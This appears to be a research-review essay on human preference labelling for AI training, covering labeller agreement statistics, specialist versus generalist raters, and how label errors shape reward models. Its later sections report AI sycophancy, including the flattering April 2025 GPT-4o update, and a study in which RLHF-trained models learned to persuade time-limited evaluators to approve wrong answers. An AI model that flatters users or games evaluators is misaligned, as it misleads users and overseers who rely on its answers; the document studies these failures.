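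Filtering explains only part of the gap between 0.389 and 0.89, because the labellers and prompts also differed, and subtracting one score from the other combines the errors in both. Still, 0.89 is a poor estimate of how often two generalists will agree on a new pair.

The filter may also explain why kappa was almost identical for the general, science and programming parts of HelpSteer3-Preference (0.896, 0.894 and 0.897). If one subject had caused more disagreement than the others, the filter would have removed much of the evidence.

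### What do labellers disagree about?

Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which labellers preferred opposite answers and at least one had more than a slight preference. Such pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Labellers strongly preferred opposite answers in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers read samples of these pairs to find the causes. One pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

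| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer discussed style and other factors in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. A labeller could reasonably prefer either. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database system). One answer described the server's strengths, and the other displayed a command prompt, as a real server would. Labellers could disagree here because they understood the request differently.

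Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. The results suggest that more careful labellers would still disagree about length and layout. But the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the prompts and answers. They may have attributed some disagreements to length when one labeller had noticed a false claim that the other missed, especially if the researchers missed it too. Three of them independently classified 50 further pairs from each set and agreed only moderately on the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

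When labellers disagree, a developer can clarify an unclear request or look up a disputed fact, but a difference in how much detail readers want is worth recording.

### Do labellers always have a preference?

Zhang's interpretation assumes that labellers who disagree hold different views. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some ratings don't express a settled view at all. Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, because they want to be cooperative or avoid seeming ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues describe three ways in which this and related problems could affect ratings of AI:

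- **Absent preferences.** The labeller has no opinion but must enter a number.
- **Constructed preferences.** The labeller forms an opinion on the spot from whatever happens to stand out, and might form a different one tomorrow.
- **Misunderstood criteria.** The labeller has a stable opinion about a different quality. For example, "helpful" might mean informative to one person, supportive to another and practical to a third.

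Repeating an item can show that a labeller has no real preference, and rewording it can show that the preference was formed only when the labeller was asked. Neither test detects a misunderstood criterion, because a labeller who always takes "helpful" to mean "supportive" will still answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that labellers misunderstand criteria in this way, but don't test it. To find out, project managers would have to ask labellers what they think the criterion means, or analyse whether different groups use it differently.

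To look for absent preferences, the researchers searched PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings. They found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange with the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 25 of these (57%) as absent preferences, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, 4 (9%) as confusion or carelessness and 1 (2%) as a genuine but unsettled view.

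In one case, a rater scored a chatbot's polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and the researchers couldn't think of any preference that would explain all three scores. In another case, a rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed a different quality each time.

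The percentages don't measure how common these problems are, because they cover only cases selected for inconsistency. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgement. They treated every inconsistent rating of a greeting as an absent preference because they saw no plausible basis for a preference, but a person who moved the slider carelessly would have produced the same inconsistent ratings.

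To study the effect of rewording, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made what the researchers considered the same request in different words. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings for the two versions differed by more than 30 points.

In the most dramatic pair, both versions were questions about how to interfere with a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first version 100 and the second 0. But this pair is debatable evidence, because the second version mentioned maximising power output, which may have sounded more like ordinary engineering. Its average rating was 15 points lower, so many people seem to have seen a difference.

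The pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence. Its two versions had almost identical averages, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22.2% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. Only 5% rated a pair of harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs that far apart. The same people who rate easy questions consistently can therefore be inconsistent when a question involves competing considerations.

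Inconsistency also affected the overall results. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters rated harm 13 points higher on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts.

The result shows that inconsistent ratings can push a verdict in one direction instead of cancelling out, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts were better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the measure may favour people who see harm everywhere. Ghafouri and colleagues also didn't test whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

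The researchers found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the variation in how consistent labellers were. A project therefore has to test labellers on the judgements they will make.

Some inconsistency is harmless. If a labeller would choose response A three times out of four, a model can reasonably learn that A is slightly better. A score that depends on irrelevant wording is a bigger problem, because the model may learn to respond to the wording.

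### Vendors and changing rules

Labellers recruited by different companies may also use the same scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, those recruited by Scale AI mostly rated one response "better" than the other. Those recruited by Translated, a language company, rated the multilingual part and more often chose "slightly better", so their overall ratings clustered around a tie.

Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its labellers, deliberately or not, to make stronger judgements. Alternatively, they suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from an older collection, may have been easier, leaving smaller differences between the answers. HelpSteer2's prompts came mostly from the same collection, and a later set of preferences for HelpSteer2 also clustered around a tie. If Scale AI also supplied the labellers for that later set, as it did for the original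 HelpSteer2 ratings, easier prompts would be the better explanation.

Giving both vendors the same pairs would show whether they use the rating scale the same way. Until someone does this, one company's "slightly better" may mean the same as the other's "better", but the two will count as different ratings when a model is trained on both.

Labellers can also seem unreliable because their instructions have changed. Rachael Sawyer, the GlobalLogic rater who works on harmful content, told the Guardian that from February 2025 a model was allowed to repeat a racial slur if the user had typed it first, but still couldn't introduce one. Google says its policies on hate speech have not changed. If Sawyer's instructions did change, a rater who followed them could rate the same item differently in January and May, and a repeat test would count this as inconsistency.

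### Who wins a consensus meeting?

Some projects try to resolve disagreements by having labellers discuss them. A GlobalLogic worker told the Guardian that other raters receive the same cases after she submits her ratings. If the ratings don't match, the raters hold a consensus meeting. She said that in these meetings the more domineering rater "bullied the other into changing their answers".

Casilli, a sociologist who studies this kind of work, told the newspaper that discussion can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the group. We can't tell from one worker's account how often bullying happens. But project staff who see only the final ratings couldn't detect it, because a labeller who has given up enters the same answer as one who has been persuaded.

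Meetings between labellers who disagree are probably most useful for facts. If one labeller has found a health service's warning about ibuprofen and blood thinners, the other can read it, so the quieter person can win the argument. No document can settle whether "You're taking good care of her" is comforting or patronising, so the more persistent labeller has an advantage. A meeting can still reveal that they understood the criterion differently.

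Agreement measured after labellers meet to discuss their ratings is weak evidence of reliability, whatever they are judging. If every meeting ends with matching answers, kappa will be 1 however much the labellers disagreed beforehand. The ratings from before the meeting show how far they agreed on their own.

### What does one quality score hide?

Projects often score a labeller with a single number, such as the share of gold items answered correctly. If the items test different skills, the score depends on how many items test each skill.

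On a test with four tone items for every factual one, a labeller who is right on 95% of tone items and 60% of factual items would score (4 × 95% + 60%) / 5 = 88% overall. A labeller who is right on 85% of tone items and every factual item would also score 88%.

| Labeller | Tone | Facts | Four tone items per factual item | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong on tone | 95% | 60% | 88% | 77.5% |
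| Strong on facts | 85% | 100% | 88% | 92.5% |

A project that requires 85% would accept both and might give either of them the ibuprofen question. With equal numbers of each type of item, the first labeller would fail, even though neither person's skills had changed.

Scoring each type of judgement separately reveals the difference, but each type needs enough items. In a test of 100 items with this mix, only 20 are factual. A labeller who gets 12 of them right scores 60%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The test would measure how well the labeller judges tone much more precisely than how well they check facts, although a factual mistake may do more harm.

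A single agreement figure for a whole pool can hide large differences between the kinds of judgement it averages. The first ratings in HelpSteer2 had a kappa of 0.472 for correctness but 0.169 for coherence.

### When does a majority vote make things worse?

As the earlier example of a popular misconception showed, a majority vote makes things worse when each labeller is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose each has a 60% chance of missing a factual error, and they work independently. A majority of three misses it if all three do, or if exactly two do:

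0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

Three labellers therefore miss the error about 65% of the time, and by the same calculation five miss it 68% of the time, so paying for five judgements gives a worse result than paying for one.

A miss rate of 60% is realistic for some faults. In Park and colleagues' experiment, crowd workers missed the gap in about 60% of the explanations that lacked a premise or step.

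Labellers can agree on most answers and still miss most of the errors. Suppose 20% of answers contain an error, each labeller independently catches 40% of those errors, and no labeller ever flags a correct answer. Two labellers then agree on all the correct answers and on 52% of the faulty ones, since both miss the error in 36% of cases and both catch it in 16%. Overall they agree on about 90% of answers, but a majority vote of three labellers still misses about 65% of the errors.

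A project that judges labellers by their agreement with the majority could remove its best fact-checker. Someone who catches every error would disagree with the majority of three ordinary labellers, who each miss 60% of errors, on 13% of all answers. Another ordinary labeller would disagree with that majority on only 9%. HelpSteer2's vendor removed people who consistently disagreed with others, which would exclude careless labellers but could also exclude anyone who checked facts more thoroughly than others did.

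These calculations assume that every error is equally hard to find. In practice, labellers might miss some errors 20% of the time and others every time. If half the errors were of each kind, the average miss rate would still be 60%, but a majority vote of three labellers would miss 55%. Voting would help only with the easier errors, however many generalists the project added.

A project could instead investigate any answer that at least one labeller flags. With three independent labellers who each miss 60% of errors, this would catch 78% of them. But if each labeller also wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, the project would have to investigate 27% of the correct answers too. That may be acceptable for medical claims that the project can check against a source. It makes less sense for tone, because a single flag may only reflect one labeller's taste, such as a dislike of exclamation marks.

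## When do specialists judge better than generalists?

In December 2024, contractors who rated Gemini's answers lost the option of skipping questions outside their expertise. Under the old guidelines, they were to skip a task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge", according to Engadget, which cites guidance seen by TechCrunch. Contractors were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and note that they didn't know the field. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* lists the only two remaining grounds for skipping: missing information, such as the full prompt or response, and harmful content that requires a consent form.

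Under the old rule, a rater with no scientific background could skip a niche cardiology question. One contractor objected that the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Google said the change wouldn't necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters would judge only what they understood, such as the formatting.

That reply depends on raters not having to judge facts, and at least one says he had to. In the Guardian report that Casilli reproduces, a GlobalLogic super rater describes getting one question on astrophysics and another on maths. He had "no knowledge" of either, but his instructions were to check the accuracy.

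### Can a labeller rate only part of an answer?

Suppose a labeller can't judge the medical claim in the ibuprofen example, so they leave the score for facts blank and rate everything else. In the earlier table, response A scores higher than B on everything except facts. A developer who puts facts first would choose B if that score were available. Without it, the comparison moves on to tone, and A, the dangerous answer, wins even though the labeller followed the rule.

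The developer can prevent this by treating the pair as undecided until somebody checks the claim. The form must therefore let the labeller withhold an overall choice, because a labeller who has to pick a winner must do so based only on the parts they could judge. The note about missing expertise must also stay attached to the scores.

Overall averages can also mislead. If 200 of 1,000 answers are technical and raters score those on style alone, the average will be too high for a model that writes well but gets the technical content wrong.

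Judging flow can also require subject knowledge. A labeller who doesn't know that drought can turn leaves yellow won't see the gap in the houseplant answer. Spelling, layout and plain wording are safer to rate without subject knowledge.

A generalist may be a better judge than a specialist of whether wording is plain. A cardiologist, for example, can easily overlook a term that a patient won't understand. Google lost this kind of feedback whenever a rater skipped a technical question under the old rule, so it had some reason to want partial ratings.

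### English teachers and crowd workers

*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) tested whether English teachers rate writing differently from crowd workers. The study used 200 short stories by Reddit users and 200 by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose stories often wandered away from the prompt. Three teachers rated every story from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk rated the same stories on the same criteria, with three workers per story.

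The table shows how many points higher the human stories scored on average. The middle column uses the average of three runs of the human stories on different days.

| Criterion | Teachers | Crowd, seeing one kind of story | Crowd, seeing both side by side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | −0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Likability | 0.73 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

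The teachers rated the Reddit users' stories and GPT-2's stories a week apart and still separated them clearly, except on grammar, where GPT-2 scored as well as the Reddit users. The crowd workers barely separated them until they saw a human story next to a GPT-2 story, and the gaps in their ratings were then about two thirds as large as the teachers'. Generalists who compare two responses already get some of this help, but the comparison may not reveal a fault that both responses share.

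Practice and time may also have contributed to the teachers' advantage, so generalists with more of both might have closed more of the gap. The same three teachers rated all 400 stories, and they said it took them 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard. Most crowd workers rated only one or two. The crowd workers were also less careful. On average, about 42% of their ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, while the teachers averaged 70 seconds on human stories and 87 on GPT-2's.

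The teachers also disagreed a great deal about individual stories. For coherence, their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.14 on human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, and the crowd workers matched the 0.14 on human stories in one of their three runs. On likability, the teachers agreed no better than chance. They agreed fairly well only on whether GPT-2's stories were relevant (0.54). Three teachers could tell a developer which of two models writes better on average, but one teacher's score for one story would be weak training data.

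Two of the teachers later met to discuss 60 of their largest disagreements, excluding those about likability. They first re-rated the stories without seeing their old scores, and in about 20% of cases one of them contradicted their own earlier rating. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories. One dispute was over slang, which one teacher marked down as ungrammatical and the other accepted because it suited the prompt. Others arose because a teacher lacked general knowledge that the story relied on, which a degree in teaching English doesn't cover.

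Using teachers cost little more. Rating 200 stories cost $187.50 with the teachers and $144 with the crowd.

Other research suggests that untrained people are better at rating some qualities of a text than others. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), untrained evaluators mostly judged surface qualities such as fluency. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a study that found crowd workers poor at judging whether a text is useful or repeats itself, but adequate for other qualities if researchers interpret the results carefully.

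### Do trained writers prefer different writing?

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested much better models than GPT-2, whose faults were obvious. They hired 28 writers, nearly all with or studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and 516 college-educated readers from Prolific then chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

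In the first test, the models worked from a prompt with instructions and sample passages. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 authors. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, with kappa in brackets.

| Question | AI version | MFA writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better written? | Prompted | 27% (0.41) | 57% (0.08) |
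| Which is better written? | Fine-tuned | 58% (0.67) | 70% (0.12) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Prompted | 29% (0.58) | 51% (0.10) |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Fine-tuned | 74% (0.54) | 80% (0.26) |

The percentages for prompted AI are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report. When the writers judged quality, they chose the human passage a little under three times as often as the AI one (73.5% against 26.5%). The reported ratio is 0.13 because it divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which squares the odds: (0.265 / 0.735)² = 0.13. It does not mean that the writers preferred human writing eight to one.

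The writers agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, but this doesn't prove that they were better judges. They had similar training and had written the human passages themselves, so they may share a taste that other readers don't. Shared taste can't fully explain their agreement, though, because they also preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to one another's.

The general readers' 57% preference for prompted AI was statistically significant, so they weren't choosing at random. But their kappa of 0.08 means that one reader's choice does little to predict another's, so a developer would need many readers to measure the preference.

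The writers' skill came partly from noticing the habits of AI prose. They chose a prompted passage less often when a commercial detector was more confident that it was AI, while the general readers' choices hardly varied with the detector's score. Clichés and similar features explained about 16% of this effect. Fine-tuning the AI cut the share of its passages that the detector flagged from 97% to 3%, and the writers no longer preferred human work.

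Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the reasons judges gave, apparently in the same experiment but with a smaller group of 131 lay judges. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easy to follow. The writers' explanations averaged 126 words, compared with 79 for lay judges, and more often pointed to a particular line. For one pair, a writer admired the second passage for its odd narrator, immersed in internet culture, whose voice revealed his character. A lay judge had to reread that passage and preferred the other because its meaning was clear.

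Both are reasonable responses to fiction, but the lay judge's standard is more useful for an answer about blood thinners, because a reader may miss a warning that takes rereading to understand.

The two groups overlap in what they look for. In an interview after the study, one of the writers admitted "looking primarily for just readability". *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also found two broad types of reader. Most lay readers belonged to the type that valued readable sentences and varied vocabulary, while most experts belonged to the type that gave more weight to themes, expressive style and emotional development.

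### What were the experts comparing?

Experts' ratings of AI writing also depend on the human writing it is compared with. In Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues' *Art or Artifice?* (2023), ten creative writing experts applied 14 yes-or-no tests to 48 stories. Stories by professional New Yorker authors passed 84.7% of the tests, while those by the AI models of the time passed between 9% and 30%. But *A Confederacy of Models* (2023), which used a different rubric and compared AI with creative writing students, didn't find AI clearly worse.

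The experts in *Art or Artifice?* agreed only moderately on single tests, with an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.41. Their counts of how many tests each story passed were more consistent, with a correlation of 0.69 between experts. Adding up the 14 test results lets some disagreements cancel out. Correlation is also unaffected when one expert is consistently stricter than another, and the wide gap between professional and AI stories made it easier for experts to rank the stories similarly. A developer who wants reliable expert judgements of a story would therefore do better to ask several narrow questions and use the total.

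### Experts as editors

A specialist can also repair a text, which is harder to do without training than choosing a favourite. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu first asked eight trained writers to edit AI paragraphs and describe each problem in their own words. The researchers merged the resulting 50 labels into seven:

- clichés
- unnecessary exposition
- purple prose
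- poor sentence structure
- too little detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tense

They kept a category only if at least four of the eight writers had raised it.

Eighteen writers then made 8,035 edits to 1,057 paragraphs, or seven to eight edits per 205 words. They used the "other" label only ten times, which suggests the list covers most faults, though people may pick the nearest label to save effort. Agreeing on a list is easier than agreeing on which sentences have the faults, as Goyal's experts showed when they marked contradictions.

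In a later comparison, experts mostly preferred the writers' edits to AI edits, and AI edits to the original paragraphs. The study had no group of untrained editors, so it shows what trained writers add but not how much of this a careful generalist would have managed. A batch of 25 paragraphs took about three hours and paid $100, or about seven minutes and $4 per paragraph.

One writer noticed that the models often used "seem to", as in "seemed to amplify", and advised cutting it unless there was real uncertainty. This is good advice for fiction, but in a medical answer, only someone who knows the evidence or has looked it up can tell whether the uncertainty is real. Cutting the phrase to improve the style could make a true sentence false.

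### Which expertise helps with which criterion?

These experiments compare people with different writing experience, so they don't show whether a doctor rates medical answers better than a generalist does. In ExpertQA, specialists judged answers in their own fields, but no generalists judged the same answers. MultiPref used both crowd workers and experts, but its overall kappa doesn't show which group judged better.

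**Subject knowledge** probably still helps with facts and with gaps in reasoning. A generalist can settle the main claim in the ibuprofen example with one search, but might dismiss response B's remark that paracetamol is "subject to individual suitability" as padding. A pharmacist would know that regular doses of paracetamol can strengthen the effect of warfarin, a common blood thinner, and would ask which drug the mother takes. The generalist could look up this interaction too, but would first have to suspect a problem.

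Subject specialists can disagree as well, especially when a question involves values, as Jafari's psychiatrists did over empathy.

**Writing expertise** helps most in judging clichés, repetition, structure and how well a text imitates a style. Experts in SummEval also noticed confusing pronouns that crowd workers missed. Expertise is less useful for predicting what ordinary readers enjoy, since the MFA writers and general readers disagreed about the text that prompted AI produced. It may not help at all in judging whether a claim is true.

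**Being the intended reader** is also a kind of expertise, and it requires no formal qualification. In Kumar's study, crowd workers' judgments agreed with those of the recipients of supportive messages more closely than the experts' did. One lay judge in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study complained about "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for them. The complaint is good evidence of how the passage affected that reader, but it doesn't show much about whether the imitation was accurate.

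For the ibuprofen answers, each of these people could answer a different question:

| Question | Suitable judge |
|---|---|
| Is the advice safe, and is anything important missing? | A pharmacist |
| Could the warning be shorter and come earlier? | An editor |
| Would a frightened relative understand it and feel comforted? | People who have cared for a sick parent |

A generalist may belong to the last group and, with enough time, can do part of the other two jobs. Whether each task reaches the right person depends on how the project routes its work, which a later section covers.

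### What xAI's cuts show

In September 2025, xAI dismissed 500 workers from its data annotation team, its largest, to cut back its generalist tutors. It also announced on X that it would increase its specialist tutors by "10X", according to *Elon Musk's xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Data Annotators*, a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle. The Decoder reports that the cuts removed a third of the team and that the new specialists would work in fields such as science, medicine and finance. Shortly before the cuts, staff had to take skills tests that were supposed to determine their future roles.

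The decision is evidence of what xAI wanted to buy. The company may have found that generalists gave poor ratings, or it may have had enough ratings of everyday answers and wanted Grok to improve in technical fields. The Decoder suggests a third reason, that AI systems are gradually taking over cheap, large-scale labelling. In either of the last two cases, xAI could have dismissed generalists whose ratings were good.

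The skills tests don't show whether specialists judge answers better than generalists. Someone can pass a medical test and still miss a false claim in a fluent answer, or give a different verdict on it a week later. To compare the two groups, a company would need both to rate the same answers, containing known errors, under the same time limit.

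## What do models learn from these ratings?

The training data doesn't mark which of the labellers' choices were mistakes, so a reward model learns from the mistakes too. The damage depends on whether labellers make mistakes at random or all make the same ones.

### Random errors and shared errors

Suppose 90% of careful labellers prefer response A to response B, but misclicks and lapses of attention flip 20% of the labels at random. The share of labels for A falls to 74%:

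0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, to ln(0.74/0.26), or 1.05. A still gets the higher reward, as it would at any flip rate below 50%, so with enough labels the reward model should still rank the two responses correctly.

| Careful labellers who prefer A | Share after 20% of labels flip | Gap from careful labels | Gap from noisy labels |
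|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Noise shrinks the strongest preferences most. When 20% of labels are flipped, the gap between two answers' reward scores cannot exceed ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, even if every careful labeller would reject the worse answer.

The size of the gap matters in the last stage of training. Suppose the model can write only two kinds of answer, and reinforcement learning finds the best balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Then:

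odds after training = odds before training × e^(gap / β)

If the starting model writes good and dangerous answers equally often and β is 1, training on the labels in the last row would cut dangerous answers to 1% if the labels had no noise, but only to 21% with noise. The developer could offset this by weakening the penalty (lowering β), but that also magnifies any error that labellers share.

In the ibuprofen example, suppose 60% of labellers make the same error of skipping the search and choosing A for its warmth. If 90% of the remaining, careful labellers choose B, the correct answer, B gets only 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of the labels. The reward gap between B and A becomes ln(0.36/0.64), or −0.58, so A, the dangerous answer, has the higher reward. Collecting more labels from this pool only makes the wrong result more certain, as adding voters does in a majority vote among people who are usually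 wrong.

If the starting model gives answers like A 20% of the time, training on this reward raises the figure to 31% when β is 1, and to 71% when β is 0.25.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result about sycophancy, which it defines as endorsing a user's false belief. Even with unlimited labels and a reward model that can fit them perfectly, training makes a model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the false belief have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. This holds at least while the penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

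The average reward depends on how strongly labellers prefer each answer. Suppose 60% of labellers prefer the agreeing answer in each of nine pairs, but 99% prefer the correcting answer in the tenth pair. In log-odds, the nine mild preferences add up to 3.65 and the one strong preference is 4.60, so the correcting answers have the higher average reward.

### Do labellers reward agreement?

Blaming labellers for a model's flattery requires evidence that they prefer flattering responses, that the reward model learns this preference and that the flattery increases during training. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looks for evidence of all three.

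Researchers had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's public helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. They then used a regression to estimate how each feature affected the labellers' choices. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Labellers also favoured truthful responses.

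A chance of 56% instead of 50% corresponds to a reward gap of only 0.24. But if β were 0.1, the formula above would turn this gap into an elevenfold increase in the odds.

Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two responses to each, one that corrected the user and explained why, and one that persuasively agreed with the user. The workers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the agreeing response for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

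This experiment tested the workers' ability to check facts more than their taste for flattery. They didn't hold the false beliefs themselves, and they had no internet access. The agreeing responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

The evidence on whether reinforcement learning increases sycophancy was mixed. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the chosen responses repeated fewer mistakes. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

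### When the user is right

Agreeing with a user is often correct. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they re-examined the evidence at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had an AI grader judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. The grader had matched human verdicts on inappropriate agreement about 92% of the time.

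They applied it to three public datasets. Crowd workers made the choices in HH-RLHF, which includes the data Sharma and colleagues used. Visitors to Chatbot Arena voted on answers to their own questions, and annotators in five countries compared four responses at a time for Community Alignment. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

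| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for valid factual claims | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. Of the three groups, the HH-RLHF workers are the closest to paid generalists. They rewarded agreement with valid factual claims much more than agreement with invalid moral ones, which a simple preference for flattery does not easily explain. However, they did favour agreement on contested moral questions, by 14.7 points.

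Even when agreement is appropriate in most of the training data because users are usually right, a reward model may learn to favour agreement in general, including with users who are wrong.

The 23.4 points for Chatbot Arena may reflect the fact that voters were judging answers to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes ratings more sycophantic, because someone with a false belief tends to prefer an answer that agrees with it. Mercor's template for paid labellers also has the same person write the prompt and rank the responses. But HH-RLHF had the larger gap overall, and the datasets differ in many other ways. A better test would have the person who asked the question and somebody else rate the same pairs of answers.

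Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. When the researchers selected the highest-scoring response from larger and larger batches, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the rest.

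This is good evidence that the reward determines the direction in which optimisation changes a model. It doesn't show where the reward models got their bias, because the experiment began with reward models that were already trained. Labellers may have preferred agreement, or the reward models may have generalised badly from sound choices.

Models can also become more agreeable without any labellers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. Rubrics that stressed values such as supportiveness produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than rubrics that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. In a separate test of 14 models, with no further training, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points.

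### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the release finished on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday the company could see something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

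The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

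Those thumbs ratings came from users, who rate answers to their own messages with no guidelines and usually no second answer for comparison. Paid labellers typically judge other people's conversations and can follow a rule against flattery. If paid labellers supplied much of OpenAI's main reward signal, their ratings were helping to restrain the flattery, but OpenAI doesn't say how much they supplied.

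OpenAI's account is also an early assessment. It doesn't report retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would show how much that signal mattered.

Users' reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. Users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 about evaluating a model with the same people who supplied its training preferences. The trial users were probably not the people who supplied this model's training preferences, but both groups could easily share a liking for agreement.

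### Can training make errors harder to catch?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks with known answers to test whether training makes a model more accurate or merely more convincing.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

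The researchers trained the reading model on two rewards, one based on people's judgements of similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked programs. Evaluators judged responses to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each one came from before or after training.

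| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time.

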